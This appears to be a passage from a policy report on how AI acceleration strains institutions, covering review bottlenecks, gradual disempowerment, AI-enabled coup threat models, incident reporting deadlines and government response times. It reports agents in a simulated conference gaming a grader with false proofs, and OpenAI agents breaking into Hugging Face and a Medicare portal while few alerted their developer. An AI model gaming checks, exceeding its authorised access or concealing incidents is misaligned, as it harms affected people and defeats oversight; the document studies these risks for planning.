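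Success in tournaments is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting an acceleration. Tournament questions have to resolve soon enough for someone to score them, and many have close precedents. A sustained acceleration of AI research over several years has few precedents, and different AI forecasters may make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. Planners can first test AI forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, such as the next model's score on judgement tasks or next quarter's success rate on OpenAI's research tasks, and use that track record when weighing their longer-term forecasts.

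## Forecasting institutions that AI is changing

AI is changing firms, agencies, courts and legislatures, so a forecast of AI progress alone isn't enough to predict how well they will cope with it. Planners tend to treat these institutions as fixed. Suppose a law requires companies to report safety incidents to a regulator whose staff can read fifty reports a month. If companies start using AI to write their reports and send five hundred a month, most will go unread even though the law hasn't changed. Planners can also make the opposite mistake of expecting a regulator to work ten times as fast because AI makes one of its tasks ten times as fast.

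### Finding the limiting step

A planner can avoid both mistakes by treating an institution's work as a series of steps:

1. List the steps that a piece of work goes through, including checks, approvals and compulsory waiting periods.
2. Estimate how much work each step can handle in a week.
3. Estimate how AI changes each of these capacities, and how it changes the amount of work that arrives.
4. Find the step with the lowest capacity, which limits the whole institution.
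5. Ask what people at that step will do when work piles up. They might hire, turn work away, check less carefully or hand the step to AI.

The table applies this to an imaginary small-claims court that uses AI for its paperwork but still requires a judge to hear each case.

| Step | Cases per week before AI | Cases per week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the filing | 150 | 600 |
| Preparing the case file | 100 | 500 |
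| Hearing and judgment | 110 | 110 |
| Enforcement | 130 | 130 |

The court's limit rises from 100 cases a week to 110, although case files take a fifth of the time to prepare. If people also use AI to draft their claims, and filings rise from 95 a week to 180, the backlog grows by 70 cases a week. After six months, it amounts to more than 16 weeks of hearings.

The fifth step of the method covers what happens next. The government could appoint more judges, but if it doubled their number, enforcement would become the limit at 130 cases. Judges could also shorten hearings and rely more on the AI-prepared file. The court would then keep up with its work, but judges would decide less of it themselves. A planner should therefore repeat the exercise whenever a new generation of models arrives or the institution changes its procedures.

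### Evidence from software

Software companies adopted AI early and record nearly every step of their work, so they provide the best evidence on limiting steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44 changes each in April 2026, compared with 21 a month in early 2025.

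Colleagues are supposed to review such changes before they enter the company's shared code. The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

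These percentages understate what happened because the total number of changes was growing. The number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, hardly more than the number of reviewers did. Comments are only a rough sign of careful reading, but it looks as though each reviewer could carefully read about as many changes as before, and the rest were approved quickly or left to AI.

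He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. These measures can miss serious incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so the gain in output is probably larger than most companies should expect.

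Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They estimated how much each generation of AI tools raised the number of commits, which are batches of saved code changes, and how much of that gain carried through to later steps. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

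The 180% rise in commits is not quite comparable with the 30% rise in releases, because only the 180% includes agents that work without supervision, which cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases. The gap continues after release, as app stores received more new apps but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The new apps may have been poor, or users' attention may have become the limiting factor.

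Demirer and colleagues also offer a less rigid version of the limiting-step method. In the court example, extra work before the limiting step is worth nothing. In their model, each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If the previous step produces x times as much and human effort stays the same, the next step produces this many times as much:

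(0.75 · x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so plentiful code is a poor replacement for scarce human effort. Even if x is infinite, the next step produces only 1.59 times as much. Five steps lie between writing lines of code and publishing a release. Applying the formula five times shows that unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, while doubling the output of the step just before release would raise them by 43%. Planners can therefore increase releases more with a modest improvement late in the process than with an enormous one at the start.

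Demirer and colleagues call this model highly stylised, and they fitted it to early autocomplete tools, which only help people write code. The model also holds human effort fixed, but a real company can move people from writing code to reviewing it. The company that He and colleagues studied did some of this, though not enough to keep up.

The studies differ on when the extra work arrives. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use, although it could not separate the effect of practice from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as soon as it came out. These users' gains stayed fairly flat until Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, then rose sharply. Reviewers have months to prepare if practice explains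 most of the gain, but their workload could jump within weeks of a release if better models explain it.

### How many firms use AI

Most of the economy is far behind software in adopting AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months. A similar forecast was accurate in 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of that year to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June matched that figure.

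Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who counts as a user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the same survey up to 9 August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI. Workers report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work. Some presumably used it without their employer's knowledge.

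Forecasters also have to be careful when reading the trend in AI adoption. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to jump because of the new question.

None of these surveys shows how much work AI does. A firm that uses a chatbot for advertising counts the same as one that lets AI approve loans. A planner making an institutional forecast needs to know which steps AI performs and whether anyone checks the result.

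### More work than people can check

The first danger is a growing oversight gap. It arises when AI speeds up production more than checking, checking depends on people, and institutions let unchecked work through instead of holding it back. All three conditions were present to some extent at the company that He and colleagues studied.

Software development shows signs of the same pressure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, though many may never become useful software. Most reviewers who answered the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a larger volume of changes and saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem.

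*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a share that has barely moved since early 2024. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The contributors it calls "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, under 30%. Their comparable rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

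One solution is to have AI check the code too, since it can work as fast as the AI that writes it. Quality measures from He and colleagues give this some support. But in the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up, possibly because the most overloaded teams are the most likely to adopt it. A more basic problem is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, and those errors will go unnoticed if nobody checks the code again.

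An institution can test how reliable an AI reviewer is on its own work by having people thoroughly review a random sample of what only AI has checked. This takes far less effort than reviewing everything. If the people find few serious errors, the institution can safely let AI check more.

### Decisions that pass to AI without anyone choosing it

Handing an overloaded step to AI can make sense for each institution and still leave people with less influence over all of them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It has four premises:

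1. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, sue and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI can increasingly replace people in these roles at a lower cost.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to make the replacement, even if their leaders would prefer not to.
4. Losses of influence reinforce each other. People who matter less to the economy have less political power, and a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their place in the economy.

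If all four hold, people could lose control of the economy and the state without any AI system trying to take over or anyone choosing that outcome. They might never regain control, which is one reason to act early.

Critics can reply that people would still own and direct the AI. If AI systems faithfully do what people want, a citizen could use one to scrutinise a budget or challenge a decision in court, and might have more influence than today. People also don't need to be economically useful to vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system obedient is not enough, because a company's AI can do exactly what the company asks while competition pushes the company further from what most people want. A vote may also protect people less when the government no longer depends on their work or taxes.

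Oil-rich countries are an imperfect comparison. Many political scientists think governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. Norway remained a healthy democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. If the comparison is sound, the condition of institutions before AI replaces most work could matter a great deal.

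The third premise is the most open to doubt, because governments can limit competition. For example, they already require human doctors to sign prescriptions, so no clinic can gain an advantage by leaving the doctor out. Such rules are harder to maintain between rival states. The surveys of firms also suggest that widespread replacement is still some way off. The evidence from software supports only the beginning of the argument, because it shows people approving work they examine less closely but doesn't show that they have lost political or economic power.

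How often officials overrule an AI system doesn't show whether they actually control decisions. An official who accepts 99% of the system's recommendations may have an excellent system or may not be reading the recommendations. An agency could find out by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and measuring the share of officials who notice. If that share falls from one year to the next, AI is effectively making more of the decisions, even if officials still have formal authority over them.

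### Fewer people needed to seize power

The need for human cooperation can also be a limiting step that protects people. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. They assume that AI will become able to do the work that now requires many people in a coup, including planning, hacking and eventually fighting. They describe three ways a small group could gain control of that work. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are personally loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty that remains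 after the government starts using them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

An intelligence explosion would make exclusive access more dangerous. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A rival that feared this could also threaten or attack first.

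The best reason for doubt is that courts, opposition parties, rival companies and foreign governments would also have powerful AI, and could use it to uncover a plot and resist it. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in areas where defence has the advantage could increase stability. A coup would still need physical force, and armies may adopt AI slowly.

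How much this helps depends on how quickly the technology spreads compared with how quickly it improves. Anthropic's unreleased models were at least three months ahead of its public ones. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Secret loyalties are a separate problem, because the spread of a compromised model helps the plotters if many institutions use copies of it.

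Davidson and colleagues propose auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions, and setting rules that prevent AI systems from helping with coups. Planners can also apply the limiting-step method by counting how many people would have to cooperate to abuse each important power, such as deploying troops or changing the instructions of a company's AI agents. If automation reduces that number from two hundred to three, the institution has lost a safeguard, even if it works better in every other way. It could restore some protection by requiring approval from several people who don't answer to the same boss.

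### What a simulated institution can show

When AI replaces soldiers and officials, it also replaces the people who might report wrongdoing. Experiments can partly show whether AI agents would report it themselves, and Google DeepMind has some early evidence from a simulated mathematics conference of 100 agents (described in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents had 71 problems to solve, and their instructions forbade cheating.

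After about an hour, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them discovered a way to make the automatic grader accept false proofs. The method spread through a shared library of accepted solutions, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems. About 14% of the agents cheated, some because they saw others succeed by cheating. Another 24% objected by warning other agents, refusing to continue or filing complaints, but nobody was reading the complaints as they came in. The objectors also had no way to remove a false proof or suspend an agent that cheated.

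The limiting step was therefore the human response. No one could respond in that period, so more whistleblowers would have made no difference. Even an organiser who read complaints once a day would have responded far too late.

The simulation shows that this kind of failure is possible even when many agents behave well, but not how common it would be. The agents all ran on the same model and had no careers or legal duties to consider. In a real case, by contrast, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cyber evaluation that led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A planner shouldn't assume that AI agents will replace human whistleblowers.

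A single run also can't show why cheating spread, since agents may copy each other or discover the same trick independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this with controlled experiments, in which some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so cutting communication between agents would not have prevented all the cheating.

Testing agents one at a time is not enough either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, and can lack safety properties that all of them have.

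Simulations are most useful for comparing rules, because researchers can run the same agents many times and change one rule. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) does something similar for government by giving AI agents official roles under different structures of authority and scoring how often they break rules or abuse their positions. Researchers could repeat the mathematics conference with a person, or a separate AI system, that reads complaints immediately and can suspend the grader. If that cut false proofs from 34 to two or three, a real research organisation would have good reason to try the same arrangement, starting with work whose results people can still check.

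## Measuring and shortening the time governments take to respond

Governments can fail in the same way as the conference organisers, because a warning is of little use if the response comes too late. A government's response time runs from a development happening to a measure against it taking effect. It has four parts:

1. Detection lasts until the government learns of the development.
2. Assessment lasts until officials understand how serious it is.
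3. Decision lasts until someone with authority chooses a measure.
4. Implementation lasts until the measure takes effect.

### Response time in doublings

A response time in months doesn't show how far AI will have advanced in the meantime. A planner can find out by dividing the response time T by the doubling time d of a measure of capability, here METR's time horizon:

n = T / d

The result n is the number of doublings that fit into the response time, and capability grows by a factor of 2^n.

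On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to do so. The audits start on 1 January 2028, eighteen months after the signing. A quantity that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in that time (4.5 doublings). If the pace doubles, so that the doubling time falls to two months, it grows 512-fold (nine doublings).

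The division is exact only if the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, eighteen months contain about 5.7 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 50.

These eighteen months cover only implementation, and the other three parts take additional time. Because the doublings in each part add up, saving four months in any part halves the final factor.

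A factor of 23 would lengthen a 16-hour time horizon to about 360 hours, or a little over two work-months, and a factor of 512 would lengthen it to about four work-years. Harm need not grow by the same factors. Some harmful tasks are already short enough for today's models, so a longer horizon adds little to them, while others may become possible quite suddenly. Harm also depends on who can use the models, what equipment they need and how good the defences are. The number of doublings is most useful as an indication of how outdated the evidence behind a rule will be when the rule takes effect.

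### The timetables of three AI laws

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers similar developers, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. An amendment has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

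| Duty | Law adopted or in force | Duty begins | Months | Doublings at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, incident reports | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Illinois, annual audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 | 4.5 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 | 3 |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 | 3 |
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 | 10 |
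| EU, AI in regulated products | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 | 12 |

The EU's high-risk rules look by far the slowest, but they mostly govern what people use AI for. A ban on discriminatory hiring software doesn't become obsolete when models can handle longer tasks. Rules about the most capable models are more likely to become obsolete, and the three laws' delays are closer together for those rules. The table also understates all the delays because it leaves out the time before adoption. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act six months before the governor signed it.

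Correction is slower still in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state's emergency management agency until January 2029 to issue its first report on how the law is working and recommend any changes. That deadline is 7.5 doublings after the signing, and the legislature would still have to act on the report. Audits happen once a year, or every three doublings. Developers must also send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of AI every three months, or less than one doubling, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

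Levi and colleagues note that the delay before audits gives developers time to build compliance programmes. A shorter delay would leave less time to find auditors with the expertise in frontier model safety that the act requires, and they may be hard to find.

### How long detection took in two incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI reports that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to find evidence the next day that its agents may have been involved. Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the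 attack to connect it with its own models.

The second incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

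| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, alert the national signals agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
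| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The breach happened on 18 June in American time, which is the date The Straits Times gives in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days instead of 83.

The government had no notice for the first 83 of the 92 days. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least another 29 it knew but had not told the government. Even a perfectly organised government could have eliminated only the last nine days of delay.

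Both cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because undetected cases can't be included. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Eighty-three days is only about 0.7 of a four-month doubling, but it is still long compared with the roughly one hour an agent needs to break into a government website.

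### Reporting deadlines

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Illinois shortens its deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Under California's deadline, it would have known 14 days sooner.

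A deadline of this kind could not have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts only when the developer learns of the incident, but better monitoring might have. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is far shorter than 83 days, though it is a single case and relies on the company's own account.

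The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Illinois covers four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

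The Medicare breach doesn't seem to fit any of them, in which case the 72-hour rule would have saved no time. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose an internal model's attacks on other companies. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, goes further by requiring reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up AI research. These reports would help officials detect acceleration as well as accidents.

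A broader definition leads to more errors and more work. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and a regulator that received all of these reports at once would need people to sort them. Early reports are also more likely to be wrong. Kwon said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to share partial information. Illinois deals with errors in early reports by letting developers amend them. It also exempts the reports from its freedom of information law, so the public will see only anonymised totals.

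Other fields already use similar deadlines. Tech Jack Solutions notes that European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach, and that American securities rules give companies four business days to disclose a material cyber incident. These examples suggest that AI companies could meet such deadlines, but they don't show how much harm the deadlines prevent.

Australia has not settled on a deadline for reporting AI incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November 2026, but one of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That could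 make them report sooner, but it could also leave some negligence unpunished.

### Technical staff already in place

Officials need people who can judge what a report means. Fist and colleagues propose giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier paired that budget with a staff of 184. Fist and colleagues consider CAISI's independence and access to senior officials more important than its size. They also want CAISI to place staff inside AI companies.

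If each company required two and a half people, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, CAISI could assess six companies every quarter with about 15 people. It would have to find people with the right skills, but 184 positions would leave plenty of staff for other work.

Most of the time saved is time otherwise spent hiring. When Services Australia fell behind on welfare and Medicare claims, the government announced 3,000 extra staff in November 2023. The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* reports that 900 people started on a single day in January 2024, and that by May the backlog had fallen from a peak of about 1.35 million claims to around 650,000. The extra staff clearly helped, but the government couldn't report results until April, five months after the announcement. Five months is more than one doubling, and AI evaluators are probably harder to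 recruit than claims processors.

An expert body can help only if agencies contact it. Australia's AI Safety Institute had existed since early 2026, but it didn't hear about the Medicare breach until four days after the portal went offline. When a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, the agency's security chief said it had not, because it had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

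Permanent staff also create a risk of capture. An official who works inside a company for months sees problems sooner, but may start to share the company's view of them or hope for a job there. Illinois will charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. The fees give the agency a steady income without using taxpayers' money, but the companies it supervises could become its main source of funding. Rotating staff and using a fee formula like Illinois's reduce both problems.

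### Delegated and emergency powers

A legislature can speed up later decisions by letting an agency change details of a law. The EU lets the European Commission amend the training-compute threshold for general-purpose models, after which the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. Illinois wrote its compute threshold into the statute, so only the legislature can change it. If the legislature waits for the state agency's first report before changing it, delegation would have saved at least two years, or six doublings.

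Delegating decisions to an agency gives elected representatives less say. Courts can also overturn a rule if the agency exceeded its delegated powers, and an agency that expects a lawsuit may still move slowly. Delegation therefore suits numbers and technical definitions better than questions such as which harms are worth preventing.

Emergency powers go further by letting officials act first and seek approval afterwards. England's first COVID lockdown took effect on 26 March 2020, the same day the health secretary signed the regulations. The House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. Acting first avoided a delay of more than five weeks when infections were doubling every few days, but it left the whole country under severe restrictions that its representatives had not approved.

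An expiry date limits the damage if officials make a mistake. In September 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned investors from betting against the shares of financial companies. It could act almost overnight because it had the power to issue emergency orders, which lapse after 30 days at most. The ban ended after about three weeks, whereas an ordinary rule could have lasted much longer. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, later said that the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the commission would not do it again.

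For AI, such a power might let a regulator order a developer to preserve its records or disconnect a particular model from the internet for 30 days. Fist and colleagues warn against creating regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. Expiry dates alone don't prevent misuse. American presidents have routinely renewed the national emergency that George W. Bush declared after the September 2001 attacks. Requiring the legislature to vote for each renewal is a stronger safeguard than letting the executive renew its own powers.

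### Plans that people have rehearsed

With a response plan, governments make some decisions in advance, such as whom to call and when to switch a system off. In the Medicare case, Services Australia's security staff found OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon, began to validate it on Monday and alerted the signals agency on Tuesday. If a plan had required them to pass on any credible report of an AI breach at once, the signals agency would have heard four days earlier and the prime minister's office eight days earlier. Such a rule would also have meant more false alarms for senior people.

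Agencies can also decide beforehand which mistakes they will tolerate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept more risk of brief outages and bad patches in return for faster repairs. Services Australia's executives discussed the effects of taking the portal offline before they agreed to do it. If they had settled this in advance, staff could have disconnected it on the Friday, four days sooner. If the email had turned out to be wrong, the public would have lost access to some statistics over a weekend.

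Having a written plan is weak evidence that an agency can respond well to an incident. The Australian National Audit Office cites a self-assessment in which 82% of government agencies said they had an incident response plan. In 2024, auditors found Services Australia's arrangements for managing incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency accepted the auditors' recommendations, but two years later news of the Medicare breach still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

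Rehearsals can expose such delays before a real incident does. In *Securing Our Future*, Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, promises a larger national exercise programme as part of A$89.3 million in new spending over four years. Fist and colleagues recommend similar preparation for a sudden acceleration of AI research. Under their proposal, CAISI would write guidelines with the companies on how much human oversight automated research needs and how to move people and compute towards safety work. Fist and colleagues think the main benefit would come from the planning itself, even if nobody followed the guidelines exactly.

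### AI tools inside agencies

AI can help most with detection and assessment, where officials have to search large amounts of material. OpenAI is using its models to look for past incidents in about 50 petabytes of data, far more than people could read. The search uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, so few agencies could afford a search that large.

Governments have started with more modest tools. iTnews' *Gov quietly launches onshore instance of GPT-4o for APS* describes two prototypes for Australian public servants in 2025, one that gives a first view of grant applications and one that answers questions about procurement rules. Tools like these can reduce the time officials spend reading, but they don't make a weekly cabinet meet more often.

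A tool that monitored Services Australia's public inbox could have flagged OpenAI's email within minutes instead of a day and a half. But anybody can write to that inbox, including people who want to mislead the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that AI systems can open new routes for attackers if they have too much access, rely on untrusted inputs or act automatically without safeguards. An agency could reduce the risk by limiting the tool to alerting staff.

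An agency may need to fix basic security flaws before it adopts more advanced AI, because a repaired flaw requires no response. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government tells agencies to fix long-neglected basics first, even though it acknowledges that AI is shortening attacks from days to hours.

### Whether faster decisions are worse decisions

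Critics of faster government can cite Services Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used averaged income data to calculate welfare debts automatically and demanded repayment from people who often owed nothing. A royal commission found the scheme unlawful and unfair. Automation sped up each decision but removed the checks that might have caught the error.

Robodebt is a strong argument against speeding up decisions about individuals without giving them a quick way to appeal. It is a weaker argument against shorter response times in general, because the scheme did so much damage partly by running for years before the government stopped it.

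Much of the delay in the Medicare case also involved no deliberation. The email sat unread for a day and a half, and another weekend passed before staff began to validate it. Cutting such waiting time doesn't make decisions less careful. But moving faster can also reduce scrutiny without any benefit. The Australian cabinet approved its new AI rules on the morning it announced them, and journalists could not study the recommendations before questioning the prime minister. The full review is still unpublished. The government doesn't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027, so allowing another day for questions would not have delayed it.

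Delegated and emergency powers do cut into deliberation, and there a planner has to weigh the time saved against the extra errors. Acting sooner is worthwhile if:

h · s > p · c · m

Acting sooner is worthwhile when hs > pcm, where h is the harm the measure prevents each month, s is the number of months saved, p is the added chance that the measure is a mistake, c is the harm a mistaken measure does each month, and m is the number of months before somebody corrects it. Suppose h and c are equal, and acting sooner saves three months but adds a 20% chance of a mistake. It is then worthwhile only if a mistake would be corrected in less than 15 months. An emergency order that lapses after 30 days is well within that limit, but a statute that nobody reviews for 30 months exceeds it.

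The numbers are only an illustration, and a government can't use such a calculation to excuse breaking the law. But it shows why governments that decide quickly also need to correct their mistakes quickly. If nobody can undo a mistake, m has no upper limit, and deciding quickly is hard to justify unless the harm from waiting is irreversible too.

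## Deciding what to settle now and what to leave for later

A mistake does more harm if nobody can undo it, so governments shouldn't treat all decisions about AI alike. They can leave many until officials know more, but they need to make others early, either because the problem will arrive before they can respond or because the people who could solve it will lose the power or the wish to do so.

### Four questions

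A planner can sort decisions by asking four questions about each one:

1. When does the problem arrive, compared with the government's response time?
2. Can people reverse the harm, and can they reverse the measure against it?
3. Will later decision-makers be better informed?
4. Will they still be able and willing to act?

A decision can wait if the problem is distant, the harm is reversible, and later officials will know more and be free to act. A government should decide now if it would probably act too late by waiting and the measure is easy to repeal. If both the harm and the measure would be permanent, a temporary measure that avoids committing to either is usually safest. In most other cases, the government can start preparing and leave the decision for later.

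The last three examples in the table come from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

| Decision | Answers that matter most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers must report on automated AI research | Acceleration could start out of public view, and a reporting rule is easy to repeal | Settle now |
| The number in a compute threshold | Later officials will know more | Set it provisionally and let an agency change it |
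| How to regulate advanced nanotechnology | It will probably arrive late, when AI can help | Leave it, but keep a few experts |
| Whether AI systems should have votes | Systems that copied themselves fastest would gain the most power, which would be hard to reverse | Do the research now, but don't grant votes yet |
| Who may settle other star systems | The first settlers could keep control indefinitely | Agree on a temporary ban |

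In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to research and other work to reduce existential risk. Early work is more likely to address the wrong problem, because people understand distant risks poorly. But choosing a direction, learning skills and recruiting people are especially valuable early on, because all later work benefits from them. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord assumed that this work would take decades. If only a few years were available, planners would have to begin specific projects before the groundwork was finished.

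### Which problems future AI systems could solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument for working only on AI alignment now and leaving all other problems until later. According to this argument, if superintelligent AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can today.

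They agree that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in paying people to search for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But they give several reasons why other work can't:

- **The problem arrives first.** AI of intermediate ability might help a small group seize power. More capable AI couldn't then restore the balance, because the group would control it.
- **Early precedents last.** Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.
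- **Some processes remain slow.** Superintelligence might not greatly speed up treaty negotiations, the training of officials or the replacement of leaders.
- **People will learn who is winning.** The United States and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, since neither knows who will develop it first. The winner would have no reason to sign such an agreement afterwards.

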